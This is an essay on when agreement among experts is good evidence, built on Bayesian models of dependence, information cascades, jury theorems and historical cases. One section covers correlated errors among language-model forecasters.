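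Duede and Evans (2024), in *The Paradox of Collective Certainty in Science*, argue that researchers need common methods and standards to understand and trust one another's work, but that sharing them also makes researchers more likely to confirm one another's mistakes. As a field becomes more uniform, its members grow more certain, but their confirmations become weaker evidence. Duede and Evans mention research which found that after eminent life scientists died early, their collaborators published less in the field, while outsiders published more and often took it in new directions. This suggests that the earlier agreement about which approaches were worth pursuing was partly due to who was working in the field.

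A layperson can check for copying by asking whether the experts formed their opinions before they heard one another's. If the experts share data, the layperson can ask whether anyone has reached the same result with other data. Shared training is harder to rule out, but agreement from people trained in another field is a good sign. Wright (2024), in *The Value of Independence between Experts*, points out that it is not enough for experts to think for themselves. Ten identical experts who each decide alone have in effect checked the same evidence ten times.

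### A guru and twenty disciples

Suppose a guru says that the water in a spring is safe to drink, and twenty disciples agree. The guru is right about such things 80% of the time, whether or not the water is safe, so the guru's opinion has a likelihood ratio of 4. If the disciples were equally reliable and independent, the twenty-one opinions would have a combined likelihood ratio of more than four trillion.

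Goldman shows why blind disciples add nothing. Write G for the guru's endorsement and D for one disciple's. The likelihood ratio for both together is:

[P(G | T) / P(G | not-T)] × [P(D | G, T) / P(D | G, not-T)]

A blind disciple always repeats what the guru says, so both probabilities in the second fraction are 1, and the combined ratio is still 4. It would also be 4 if the disciple repeated 40% of the guru's true opinions and 40% of the false ones, and otherwise kept quiet. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". A disciple who always agrees with the guru is also right 80% of the time, so a layperson who checked only the disciples' records would find all twenty reliable.

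Coady replies to Goldman in *When experts disagree* (2006) that totally dependent opinions can sometimes count for more than a single opinion. According to Alves and Posselt's *Desacordo e Deferência a Especialistas*, his objection is that Goldman treats the guru's reliability as fixed, whereas a layperson is usually unsure of it. For example, people who trust a weather forecaster may be good at judging forecasters even if they are bad at forecasting the weather.

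Suppose the layperson thinks the guru is equally likely to be a real expert, who is right 80% of the time, or a fraud who guesses. The guru's word alone then raises the layperson's probability that the water is safe from 50% to 65%. Suppose also that a villager would become a disciple of a real expert with probability 60% and of a fraud with probability 20%. Learning of one disciple raises the probability that the guru is a real expert to 75%, and the probability that the water is safe to 72.5%. Twenty disciples who had each assessed the guru separately would make it almost certain that the guru is a real expert. But they could not raise the probability that the water is safe above 80%, because even a real expert is wrong 20% of the time.

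Coady is right that these disciples add some evidence, but Goldman's formula implies the same. True statements are more likely to come from real experts, and real experts attract more disciples. A given villager is therefore more likely to be following the guru if the guru's statement is true (45%) than if it is false (31%).

How the disciples chose their guru also matters. Pescetelli and Yeung (2019), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, had people judge which of two briefly displayed boxes contained more dots, then hear a virtual adviser's opinion. Even participants who never learned the right answers could tell good advisers from bad ones, apparently by noticing who agreed with them when they felt sure. This works when the adviser's mistakes are unrelated to the participant's, but it leads people to overrate advisers who share their mistakes. If the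 disciples chose their guru because the guru already agreed with them about water, their choice would be poor evidence of the guru's skill.

Jennifer Lackey, another philosopher, argues that a follower whose belief rests entirely on another person's word can still add support if they have assessed that person's reliability, stayed alert to contrary evidence and compared the claim with what they already know. Suppose each disciple would notice and object 10% of the time when the guru is wrong, and would never object when the guru is right. One disciple's agreement then has a ratio of only about 1.1. If the disciples notice errors independently of one another, the agreement of all twenty has a ratio of about 8, which raises the total from 4 to about 33. If the guru taught them all what to look for, they would probably miss the same errors. In the extreme case, either all of them notice an error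 or none does, and the total is only 4.4.

Lackey agrees that blind disciples add no evidence, but she attributes this to their irrationality. She argues that irrational disciples are not the guru's equals as judges, so their opinions deserve no weight. This explanation needs no principle about dependence. Barnett replies that whether they are equals depends on what makes two people equals, since a blind disciple is exactly as accurate as the guru. The people who judge chickens by their strut are a harder case for Lackey, because they are all equally rational and accurate, yet the millionth person's judgment adds no evidence to the first's.

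Barnett proposes instead that an opinion adds nothing if someone who knew the other opinion could have predicted it with certainty. By this test, disciples add something if they might have caught an error, but not if they are known never to change their minds, even if they check the guru's claims. If the layperson already knows that the disciples assessed the guru and approved, their approval is evidence, but their agreement about this particular spring adds nothing more. The approval would count just as much if they had never heard about the water.

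The test needs an exception for disciples who disagree at random. Suppose a disciple rolls a die, contradicts the guru on a six and otherwise agrees. Nobody can predict this disciple's opinion with certainty, but it adds no evidence, because the die has no connection with the water. Barnett recognises such cases and treats them separately. Goldman's formula needs no exception, because the disciple agrees five times in six whether the guru is right or wrong. A layperson can therefore ask the same question about any disciple: would this person have been less likely to agree if the guru had been wrong?

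Laypeople often don't know how the experts formed their opinions. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that people should then assume independence until they have evidence against it. Goldman rejects this because experts in one field often influence one another, directly or through a third person. That seems right, and it means a smaller group can outweigh a larger one. If three strangers each tested the spring in their own way, were each right 80% of the time and called the water unsafe, their combined likelihood ratio would be 64 to 1. The guru and twenty blind disciples provide only 4 to 1 on the other side, so the evidence would favour the three by 16 to 1.

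### Dependence that strengthens agreement

Some kinds of dependence make agreement *better* evidence. Suppose Beth and Chad have complementary skills, so that at least one of them is strong on any question. Each is still right five times in six, but they never make the same mistake. When they agree, they must be right, whereas two independent students who agree would be wrong about 4% of the time. Barnett notes that real cases are unlikely to be this extreme, but weaker versions are probably common, such as when a statistician and a biologist review the same trial.

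Wright uses a related point to criticise Dellsén's claimed proof that, other things being equal, agreement among experts is better evidence when they decide more autonomously. The proof assumes that a more dependent group is no more likely than a less dependent one to agree on a *true* claim. Since more dependent experts agree more often overall, this assumption implies that all their additional agreement is on false claims. Wright observes that the result would reverse if both groups were instead equally likely to agree on a false claim.

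Influence between experts can weaken or strengthen the evidence their agreement provides. Two independent experts who are each right 60% of the time both endorse a true claim 36% of the time and a false one 16% of the time, a ratio of 2.25. Suppose they influence each other and so agree more often, although neither becomes more accurate. If this raises the rate at which both endorse false claims to 26%, the ratio falls to about 1.4. If it instead raises the rate for true claims to 46%, the ratio rises to about 2.9.

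Which of these happens depends on how the experts influence each other. Wright imagines two experts, Iris and Jill, who can each rule out some but not all of the alternatives to a hypothesis. If they explain their reasons to each other, they may rule out the rest together, and it is then more likely that they agree because the hypothesis is true. If Iris merely takes Jill's word for it, she doesn't use her own knowledge, and she will adopt Jill's mistakes as readily as Jill's discoveries.

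### The limit set by shared evidence

According to Condorcet's theorem, a large enough majority is almost certain to be right. The theorem requires votes to be independent given the truth, but Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann point out in *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises* (2013) that common causes break this assumption even if the voters never talk to one another. For example, a misleading document that every juror has read makes them all more likely to be wrong at once.

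One way to repair Condorcet's jury theorem is to assume that votes are independent given the "problem" voters face, rather than given the right answer alone. The problem includes the right answer and everything that influences several voters, such as shared evidence. Once the problem is fixed, only private influences still vary, such as one juror's lapse of attention, so it is much more reasonable to treat the votes as independent.

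Under this repair, voters may do worse than a coin toss on problems with misleading evidence, so Dietrich and Spiekermann also replace Condorcet's assumption about accuracy. They assume that voters' accuracy is more likely to be above 50% by any given margin than below it by the same margin. Larger groups still do better under these assumptions, but the probability that the majority is right approaches only the probability of facing a problem on which voters tend to be right. If one problem in ten has misleading evidence, the majority in a group of a million voters will still be wrong about 10% of the time.

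The same limit applies to unanimous agreement. Suppose several doctors examine one scan, which points to the right diagnosis 90% of the time, whether or not the patient has the disease. Each doctor independently reads the scan correctly 80% of the time. A diagnosis of disease from one doctor has a likelihood ratio of about 2.8. If three doctors all diagnose the disease, the ratio is 7.9, and with ten it is 9.0. More doctors cannot raise it above 9, the ratio for the scan itself (0.9/0.1). Treating the ten diagnoses as independent and multiplying their ratios would wrongly give about 35,000.

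This holds whenever the truth affects experts' opinions only through their shared evidence. Write C for any pattern of opinions, and e for a possible state of the evidence, such as a scan that looks diseased. Then:

P(C | T) / P(C | not-T) ≤ the largest value of P(e | T) / P(e | not-T)

The experts' opinions can at best reveal what the evidence is, so they cannot support the claim more strongly than the most favourable evidence would. Additional doctors reduce the risk that someone has misread the scan, but not the risk that the scan itself is misleading. The patient needs another test to reduce that risk. If a second scan were equally accurate and its errors were unrelated to the first scan's, ten doctors reading each would raise the ratio to about 81.

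### The effective number of experts

When experts estimate a quantity, such as a year or a price, a simple formula gives the number of independent experts their average is worth. Suppose n experts' estimates are equally accurate, with an error variance of σ² (a measure of how far they typically fall from the truth). Suppose also that the errors of any two experts have a correlation of ρ, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The variance of the average is:

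σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

For m independent experts it would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of experts:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If the errors of 100 experts have a correlation of 0.2, the group is worth 100/20.8, or about 4.8, independent experts. As the group grows, this figure approaches 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation, so at a correlation of 0.2 no number of experts can be worth more than five independent ones. Robert Clemen and Robert Winkler published this limit in 1985, in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*.

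| Correlation of errors (ρ) | 10 experts | 100 experts | 1,000 experts | Ceiling (1/ρ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6.9 | 16.8 | 19.6 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

When experts' errors have a correlation of 0.2, going from 100 experts to 1,000 adds almost nothing. Replacing 50 of the 100 with equally accurate experts from another field would help much more if the two fields' errors were unrelated. Each group of 50 would be worth about 4.6 independent experts, and the two together about 9.3.

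The correlation in the formula is between the experts' *errors*. Accurate experts' estimates of many different quantities will be highly correlated because they all follow the same right answers, and that correlation does no harm. Measuring the correlation of errors requires known answers, so nobody can measure it directly for unresolved forecasts. The formula also assumes that every pair of experts is equally correlated, which is rarely true, but it is a much better guide to the value of a large panel than the number of members is.

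### Information cascades

A whole group can end up relying on two people's evidence even if everyone in it is rational and nobody trusts a guru. The economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch described this in 1992 and called it an informational cascade.

Suppose an experimenter secretly chooses one of two urns with equal probability. The white urn contains two white balls and one black, and the black urn contains two black balls and one white. People take turns to draw a ball from the chosen urn, look at it privately, put it back and announce which urn they think was chosen. They hear the earlier guesses but don't see the earlier draws.

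1. Anna draws a white ball and guesses the white urn, which is now twice as likely as the black one.
2. Ben also draws white and guesses white. If he had drawn black, the evidence would have been balanced, and we can suppose that he would have trusted his own draw. His guess therefore reveals his ball.
3. Clara draws black. She can infer two white draws from the earlier guesses, and her own draw cancels only one of them. White is still twice as likely, so she guesses white.
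4. Dan knows that Clara would have guessed white whatever she drew, so he learns nothing from her guess. He is in the same position that she was in, and he guesses white too.

Everyone after Dan reasons the same way. If twenty-one people guess white, their agreement reflects only two draws, with a combined ratio of 4 to 1. Cascades of this kind settle on the wrong urn 20% of the time. If all twenty-one people had shown one another their balls and guessed the majority color, they would have been wrong less than 6% of the time.

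Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt tested this with students in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (1997). Six participants took turns guessing between urns like these, and each earned $2 for a correct guess. In the main version, cascades formed in 41 of the 56 rounds (73%) in which the draws made one possible. Some settled on the wrong urn. In another version, with a different mix of balls in the urns, about a third of the participants tended simply to count the draws on each side when Bayes' rule would have led to a different guess.

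Given what Clara knows, white is the better guess, but by making it she hides her own evidence from everyone who guesses after her. A scientist who reads two favourable studies and then dismisses their own contrary result may do the same. That result might have been weak evidence alone, but a dozen like it from different laboratories could have overturned the consensus. A layperson should therefore give more weight to experts who published their evidence or gave their opinions before hearing anyone else's.

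### Language models that make the same mistakes

AI systems have recently become good enough at forecasting for people to consult them as experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) reports that several systems are statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in accuracy. The comparison relies partly on extrapolation, because the superforecasters last made forecasts for the benchmark in 2024. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, combines forecasts from several language models.

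When ten language models agree on an answer, their judgments may be far from independent, because companies train them on much of the same text and by similar methods. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models picking at random among the three wrong options of a four-option question would match a third of the time.

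Models from the same company, or with the same architecture, tended to make more similar errors. The more accurate models made highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. A panel made up of the best model from each of several companies may therefore be less varied than it seems.

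Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If their errors are independent and spread evenly over the wrong options, an answer they agree on is right 98% of the time. Now suppose they tend to get the same questions wrong, so that both are wrong on 10% of questions instead of 4%. Suppose also that when both are wrong, they choose the same wrong option 60% of the time. An answer they agree on is then right only 92% of the time, so it is wrong about four times as often.

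Neither study measured errors in forecasts, which could be more or less correlated than errors on tests. Forecasting systems that search for different information may make more varied mistakes, but systems that find the same news article may all be misled by it. Researchers could measure this correlation directly using ForecastBench's resolved questions.

Asking one model to work for longer does not produce independent opinions either. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) found in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that a model's errors at different steps of a long task are correlated, because each step builds on what the model has already written. Five reviews by a model of its own forecast are therefore not five independent forecasts. Human experts could also become less independent if many consult the same few models before giving their opinions, even if they have never met or read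 one another's work.

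## What caused the agreement

A consensus supports a claim to the extent that the truth of the claim, acting through evidence, explains the agreement better than rival explanations do. Doctors who read the same scan base their opinions on a shared source, but their agreement is still evidence because scans of sick and healthy patients usually look different. If a ruling party orders experts to agree, their agreement is not evidence, because the order has the same effect whether the claim is true or false.

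Coercion is the most obvious rival explanation, but others involve no threats. Experts may share an interest in having the claim accepted, as the geneticists of 1956 did when they hid their disagreements about radiation, or as employees with shares in an AI company might. If journals and grant panels favour one answer, a young researcher who doubts it may keep quiet or choose another topic to protect their career. Selection into a field can also produce agreement without anyone changing their mind. If one student in ten believes that handwriting reveals character, and only those students train as graphologists, all graphologists will believe it. Researchers may also follow fashion, which Miller warns can change the accepted theories without improving them.

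### Would the experts have agreed if the claim were false?

The counterfactual test, whether experts would have agreed even if the claim were false, applies to all these rival explanations of their agreement. Suppose experts in a field reach a consensus on 60% of true claims of a certain kind and 5% of false ones. Their agreement then has a likelihood ratio of 12 and would raise a claim's probability from 25% to 80%. If pressure to agree raises the rate for false claims to 55%, the ratio falls to about 1.1, and agreement raises the probability from 25% to only about 27%.

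Real pressure would probably raise the first figure too, because it also makes people agree on true claims. If pressure is present 53% of the time and always produces agreement, experts will agree on about 55% of false claims and 81% of true ones, a ratio of about 1.5. Someone who learned that nobody had applied pressure in this case could go back to a ratio of 12, and someone who learned that pressure was present should go down to 1. Investigating why experts agree can therefore be well worth the effort, even for someone who cannot follow their arguments.

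Pressure sometimes works against a consensus. If it prevents agreement on true and false claims equally often, the ratio stays at 12. But agreement is usually easier to prevent when the evidence for a claim is weak, so a consensus that forms despite pressure may be better evidence than one that formed without it.

### A model of agreement under pressure

In *A Castro Consensus*, Montañez, Lay and Allen use Bayes' rule to model how dependence and pressure affect agreement. The title refers to elections in Fidel Castro's Cuba, where candidates needed the backing of organisations under government influence, so overwhelming support for the Communist Party revealed little about what voters thought.

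They begin with independent witnesses. Write h for the starting probability of the claim, t for the probability that all the witnesses affirm it if it is true, and f for the probability that any one witness affirms it if it is false. If all N witnesses affirm the claim, its probability becomes:

t × h / (t × h + f^N × (1 − h))

Montañez and colleagues choose numbers that are very unfavourable to the claim. Its initial probability is one in a billion. The witnesses would agree unanimously only 10% of the time if it were true, and each witness would affirm it 95% of the time if it were false. If 500 witnesses all affirm the claim, it is still about 93% likely to be true, because they would all affirm a false one only about seven times in a trillion.

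This result depends on unanimity. At least 450 of the same 500 witnesses would almost always affirm a false claim, so a 90% majority would be no evidence that a claim is true.

In the next model, the witnesses are dependent. They testify one after another, and each is more likely to affirm the claim if more of the earlier witnesses did. A consensus usually forms, but it is as likely to reject the claim as to affirm it, whether or not the claim is true.

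A consensus can also be slow to change. In a further version, each witness's impression of the prevailing opinion is a weighted average of the previous witness's impression and the latest testimony. Suppose everyone has rejected the claim so far and everyone affirms it from now on. The prevailing opinion will seem to favour the claim only after seven affirmations if the latest testimony has a weight of 10%, and only after 69 if the weight is 1%.

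Montañez and colleagues model outside pressure by setting a minimum probability, α, that a witness affirms the claim whatever the others have said. Where W is the witness's impression of the prevailing opinion, g(W) rises from 0 to 1 as that opinion becomes more favourable, and β is the maximum probability:

P(witness affirms) = α + (β − α) × g(W)

If α is 0.25, even a witness who has heard only denials affirms the claim a quarter of the time. In the simulations, pressure usually led the group to a consensus on the favoured position, although a near-consensus against it could occasionally form when the pressure was weak.

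A final model mixes independent judgement with reliance on others. Suppose each of 13 witnesses would affirm a false claim half the time if judging alone. All 13 would affirm it about once in 8,000 trials if they judged independently, and about half the time if each relied entirely on the others.

Montañez and colleagues do not claim that their models capture how real people reach agreement. The models are also biased against dependence, because they keep the probability of agreement on a *true* claim the same however dependent the witnesses are. As Wright pointed out, real experts who explain their reasons to one another may agree on more truths as well as more falsehoods. Even in the models, a little dependence makes little difference when the witnesses are fairly reliable. The paper concludes that people should trust a consensus only as far as its members are free to disagree. That is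 a good rule of thumb, but the simulations cannot show how much trust a given degree of freedom deserves.

### Tucker's three conditions

A layperson cannot measure α for a real scientific community, but can often find out who its members are and what might have influenced them. In *The epistemic significance of consensus*, Tucker argues that a consensus is a better indicator of knowledge if the group is uncoerced, large and "uniquely heterogeneous". Each condition makes it harder to explain the agreement by anything other than shared knowledge.

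A group is heterogeneous in this sense if its members do not share an ideology, interest or other property that could explain why they agree. Miller reports that Tucker compares this to a controlled experiment. If the members of a test group have only a drug in common, the drug probably explains their recovery. A group is *uniquely* heterogeneous if no equally varied group agrees on an incompatible view.

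Tucker gives two examples in *Historiographic Revision and Revisionism*. The historians who agree that the Holocaust happened are Jewish and Gentile, German and British, left-wing and right-wing, while those who deny it are all Nazis or Nazi sympathisers. In the nineteenth century, Czech nationalists treasured some supposedly medieval poems. Tomáš Masaryk, who led the national movement and later became Czechoslovakia's first president, helped expose them as forgeries. National bias cannot explain why he agreed with the poems' critics, since it would have led him to defend them.

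The size of the group matters because a small group may have hidden ties. In a passage that Godfrey quotes, Tucker imagines four scientists who agree, but who could be a professor, her assistant, a former student and a junior colleague who needs her vote to get tenure. Tucker thinks hundreds of people in different places, institutions and professions are usually enough. When only a handful of people are competent to judge, they may well know the answer, but he advises outsiders to follow their reasoning rather than rely on their agreement. That advice does not help a layperson, who may have to remain unsure.

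The philosopher Miriam Solomon objects that people often reach the same view for a variety of bad reasons. Tucker replies that this should be rare in a varied group. Suppose the group divides into n subgroups, each with its own bias, B1 to Bn. If the biases work independently, the probability that they all lead to the same consensus C is:

P(C | B1) × P(C | B2) × ... × P(C | Bn)

With ten subgroups and a probability of 70% for each, the product is less than 3%. Tucker thinks consensus is usually much more probable than that if the group has knowledge.

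Miller agrees with Solomon and gives the example of stomach ulcers. For about thirty years from the mid-1950s, doctors agreed that excess acid caused ulcers, until Barry Marshall and Robin Warren showed that bacteria were responsible. Several separate influences favoured the mistaken view. A prominent scientist published an apparent refutation of the bacterial theory in 1954, and physiologists thought the stomach was too acidic for bacteria to survive. Drug companies also had little reason to support a theory on which a single course of antibiotics could replace years of antacids. If three influences each independently have a 90% chance of persuading their part of the profession, all three succeed 73% of the time.

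Miller also points out that Tucker's product is the probability of *complete* agreement. If 100 people are each 95% likely to accept a claim, all of them accept it only 0.6% of the time, but at least 90 do so about 99% of the time. Size and variety therefore offer much less protection if a consensus can include some dissenters.

These replies are sound objections to the formula, but variety among the people who agree can still be valuable if some of them had a reason to resist the claim. Ulcer doctors were subject to different kinds of influence, but all of it favoured the theory that acid causes ulcers. Masaryk's agreement with the critics was stronger evidence because he had a motive to disagree.

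### Miller's three conditions

Miller accepts that a consensus indicates knowledge when knowledge best explains it, but replaces Tucker's conditions with three that are matters of degree: social calibration, apparent consilience of evidence and social diversity.

Social calibration means that those who agree share standards of evidence, a formal language (such as a theory's equations) and a basic description of what exists (such as that matter consists of particles). Agreement on words alone does not meet this condition. At the 1994 United Nations population conference in Cairo, for example, participants agreed on a document with terms such as "women's empowerment" and "reproductive rights", which each could interpret in their own way.

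Experts can meet this condition while disagreeing about deeper questions. Physicists who interpret quantum mechanics in incompatible ways still use the same mathematics and expect the same experimental results. Miller would say their consensus covers the mathematics and the results, but not any particular interpretation.

Evidence is apparently consilient when several kinds of evidence seem to support the same conclusion and nobody is ignoring or suppressing evidence against it. This condition rules out agreement based on a quirk of one method. For example, a pattern that appears under only one type of microscope may come from the microscope. Miller requires only *apparent* consilience because scientists have no single accepted way to decide whether mixed evidence really converges. Their many methods for combining studies can give different answers, and all require judgement.

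Tucker looks only at the people who agree. Miller thinks Tucker values variety among them largely because different people tend to use different evidence. But they may all happen to use the same evidence, so Miller requires variety in the evidence itself. This closes a gap in Tucker's account but makes the test harder to use, because a layperson can find out where scientists work and who pays them more easily than whether their studies converge.

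Social diversity means that the people who agree differ in background, employer, funding and other respects that could affect their judgement. Miller imagines a consensus that passive smoking does not cause lung cancer. Population studies find no link, and chemical studies suggest that smoke becomes less harmful in open air. Tobacco companies are then found to have supported all the research. The two kinds of evidence still seem to agree, but the industry's influence now explains this better than the idea that smoke is harmless. To rule out such influence, Miller wants agreement from researchers in the public and private sectors, with different financial ties, and from both smokers and non-smokers.

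According to Miller, the philosopher Jacob Stegenga thinks that more rigorous methods of assessing evidence could do this job, and that too much diversity hinders common standards. Stegenga seems right that diversity for its own sake proves little, since a panel from twenty countries would not help if tobacco companies paid every member. Miller replies in effect that diversity also guards against influences nobody has thought of, much as random assignment does in a clinical trial. That is a reason to value general diversity, but a layperson who suspects a particular influence should first look for experts free of it.

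### Three cases

Soviet biologists' agreement with Lysenko fails Tucker's first condition, that a consensus be uncoerced. Scientists who did not support the doctrine risked being sent to a labour camp, and Nikolai Vavilov, the country's leading plant geneticist, had died in prison in 1943. The agreement also fails Miller's conditions, because the authorities suppressed the evidence for genes. But a government can coerce scientists of many backgrounds into reporting favourable results, so someone who checked only for diversity and apparent consilience might be fooled. Tucker is therefore right to make the absence of coercion a separate condition.

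A layperson abroad could have seen the problem at the time. Lysenko announced the party's approval at the 1948 meeting, and the Soviet government published the proceedings, including an English translation in 1949. Geneticists in countries where the party had no power still believed in genes. A Soviet reader could see the announcement but had much less chance to hear from foreign geneticists, and might have taken the party's approval as a sign that the doctrine was correct.

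Why geologists rejected continental drift is harder to determine. In 1912 Alfred Wegener, a German meteorologist, proposed that the continents had once been joined and had since moved apart. He cited coastlines that seemed to fit together and matching rocks and fossils on opposite sides of the Atlantic. Most geologists rejected the idea until the 1960s, and those in the United States were especially confident that it was wrong. They were a large group, and nobody forced them to agree.

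American geologists had similar training and theoretical commitments, so the group was less varied than you would expect from its size. The dissenters had no obvious shared bias. Arthur Holmes in Britain suggested that slow currents inside the Earth could move continents, while Alexander du Toit in South Africa collected evidence of matching rock formations. The consensus also failed Miller's condition about evidence, because many opponents of drift explained the fossils by land bridges that had later sunk beneath the ocean, but other evidence suggested that continental rock was too light to sink.

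A layperson in 1930 could have noticed some of this. Petroleum geologists had held a symposium on continental drift in New York in 1926 and published papers from both sides. But someone who consulted only American geologists would have heard mostly confident rejection and seen no sign of threats or bribes.

The counterfactual test would have helped more. It asks whether geologists would have known by 1930 if the continents were moving. They could not measure movements of a few centimetres a year, and they had hardly explored the ocean floor, where much of the decisive evidence was later found. They would probably have rejected drift whether or not it was happening, so their rejection was weak evidence against it. They were right that the forces Wegener proposed were far too weak to move continents, but the continents could have been moving for some other reason.

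The agreement that smoking causes lung cancer passes this test much more easily. In 1964 a committee of ten experts told the US Surgeon General that cigarette smoking causes lung cancer in men. Researchers had compared cancer patients with other patients, followed large groups of smokers and non-smokers for years, produced tumours in animals with tobacco tar, and examined smokers' lung tissue. They used ordinary medical and statistical standards, and the different kinds of evidence supported the same conclusion.

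The strongest financial pressure was against the conclusion. The tobacco industry could veto candidates for the committee, and about half of the committee members smoked. Richard Doll, who helped establish the link in Britain, had at first expected the cause to be road tar or car exhaust, and he gave up smoking during the research. If cigarettes had been harmless, it is hard to see why people like these would have agreed that they cause cancer. A newspaper reader in 1964 could have understood this reasoning without knowing any statistics.

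According to Miller, Solomon sets a stricter standard, under which a consensus is justified only when one theory has all the empirical success and its rivals have none. Oreskes objects in *The devil is in the (historical) details* that arguably no theory has ever met this standard, not even plate tectonics, which is the modern successor to Wegener's theory and Solomon's own ideal case. If so, a layperson who applied the standard would never trust a consensus. It seems better to treat the conditions as matters of degree, as Miller does, and to ask how much each unmet condition raises the probability that experts agree on something false.

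### Objections to judging a consensus by its causes

Experts can agree on a true claim for a bad reason, such as government coercion. Miller accepts this, and says that when a consensus is not based on knowledge, the agreement gives no additional support to the claim. The arguments and data behind the claim may still be convincing. Someone who discovers that coercion produced a consensus should therefore return to the probability they would have given the claim without the consensus.

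Learning that a government coerced scientists into agreeing on a claim can be evidence against the claim, because governments seldom need threats to make scientists accept what the evidence already shows. If a government enforces agreement on 2% of true claims and 6% of false ones, learning that it enforced agreement on a particular claim divides the odds that the claim is true by three.

Another objection is that every consensus has social causes, since scientists depend on teachers, funders and colleagues for most of what they believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Epistemology* describes writers from the 1960s and 1970s who attacked the idea of objective truth and wanted to replace "rational" approaches to science. They included members of the Strong Programme, a school of sociologists who sought the same kinds of social explanation for true beliefs as for false ones.

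A social cause competes with the truth as an explanation of agreement only if it would have produced that agreement even had the claim been false. Public money paid for much of the research on smoking, and without it doctors might have taken longer to agree. But the money paid for studies that could have failed to find a link between smoking and disease. Ambition can make agreement more reliable if scientists become famous by refuting what their colleagues believe.

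The most practical worry is that people will use the test to dismiss any consensus they dislike. One reader of Godfrey's article objected that everyone who wants to ignore contrary opinions already uses a checklist like Tucker's. Godfrey's own example shows how this can happen, because whether dissenters look like a narrow group with a shared bias can depend on who describes them. Godfrey complains that critics portray writers who think Jesus never existed as uniformly hostile to Christianity, when these writers include Buddhists and even Christians.

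Suspecting that pressure produced a consensus weakens the evidence, but the evidence becomes worthless only when strong pressure is nearly certain. Suppose again that, without pressure, a consensus forms on 60% of true claims and 5% of false ones, a ratio of 12. Someone who sees a 10% chance that pressure was strong enough to guarantee agreement should reduce the ratio to about 4.4, and someone who sees a 1% chance should reduce it to about 10.

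A critic therefore needs to show that the influence existed and that it would have led experts to this conclusion even if the conclusion were false. Saying that climate scientists agree in order to win grants may explain why people want to study the climate, but not why they should all find that humans are warming it. A scientist who proved that the warming was natural would become famous, and oil companies would have good reason to fund the research. The critic should also apply the test to people who reject the consensus. Oreskes notes that dissent has been used politically against the evidence on both tobacco and climate change, so a layperson who distrusts the majority's motives has at least as much reason to ask who pays the dissenters.

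## Whether dissent weakens or strengthens a consensus

A layperson who knows that the experts are independent can weigh dissent by subtracting the dissenters from the experts who agree. If each expert is correct 60% of the time, one rejection cancels one endorsement, so unanimous agreement among 100 experts is about 11 times as strong evidence as a split of 97 to 3.

Laypeople seldom know whether the experts are independent, but the number of dissenters can help them judge. Dellsén notes in *Disagreement and Consensus in Science* that laypeople can also find out this number more easily than they can assess the evidence or study how a field works.

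### Why 97% might be better than 100%

In *Consensus versus Unanimity*, Dellsén argues that a little dissent often makes an agreement better evidence. The premises are that scientists are fallible, so some will reject a theory even if it is true, and that they tend to conform. In psychology experiments, people conform most when the majority is unanimous, and much less once anyone dissents. Scientists conform too. In the early twentieth century, after the eminent French physicist René Blondlot announced a new form of radiation, N-rays, several French colleagues reported seeing these rays, which do not exist.

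Dellsén uses "groupthink" for an extreme case in which a majority accepts a theory and virtually all the other experts then adopt it regardless of the evidence. Groupthink tends to produce unanimity, whereas a few experts will usually dissent if they are fallible and judge for themselves. A few dissenters are therefore evidence against groupthink.

In Dellsén's example, a layperson knows that at least 51 of 100 experts accept a theory and sees a 1% chance of groupthink. Without groupthink, each of the other 49 experts accepts a true theory 90% of the time and a false one 10% of the time. Write G for groupthink, T for the theory and E for the number of experts who accept it. The likelihood ratio is:

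[P(E | G) × P(G) + P(E | T, not-G) × P(not-G)] / [P(E | G) × P(G) + P(E | not-T, not-G) × P(not-G)]

Support for the theory peaks when 95 experts accept it. Unanimity gives only about as much support as 86 acceptances.

If the theory is true and there is no groupthink, exactly 95 of 100 experts accept it about 18% of the time, and all 100 accept it about 0.6% of the time. If groupthink produces unanimity 30% of the time and exactly 95 acceptances 2% of the time, the likelihood ratio in favor of the theory is about 900 for 95 acceptances but only 2.9 for unanimity, because groupthink accounts for so much of the unanimity.

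Dellsén applies the argument to the count of climate abstracts. Of the abstracts that took a position, 1.9% rejected human-caused warming and 1.0% were uncertain. He concludes that 97% agreement probably gives laypeople more reason to believe in human-caused warming than 100% would, other things being equal.

He exempts claims that experts could hardly be wrong about, such as that the Earth is round or that bacteria cause tuberculosis. He also exempts laypeople who know something important that the experts have missed. The first exemption matters a great deal. If each of the 49 experts would accept a true theory 99.9% of the time and a false one 0.1% of the time, unanimity has a ratio of about 300, while 95 acceptances provide almost no evidence.

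Climate change may now be close to that kind of case. The most published experts in the survey by Myers and colleagues were unanimous. It would be odd to trust them less for that, since it is more likely that they agree because they know the evidence better. Dellsén can accept this, because his comparison holds everything else equal. But a layperson who sees dissent disappear has to judge whether the evidence has improved or the pressure to conform has grown, and cannot tell from the percentages alone.

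### Disagreement about other theories

In *When Expert Disagreement Supports the Consensus*, Dellsén argues separately that when experts agree on one theory, their disagreement about others in the same field is a reason to trust what they agree on. For example, climate scientists have disagreed about whether global warming recently paused and, if so, why. Some sceptics cite this as a reason to distrust climate science in general, but Dellsén argues that if the scientists had accepted human-caused warming by following the crowd, they would probably have followed the crowd about the pause as well.

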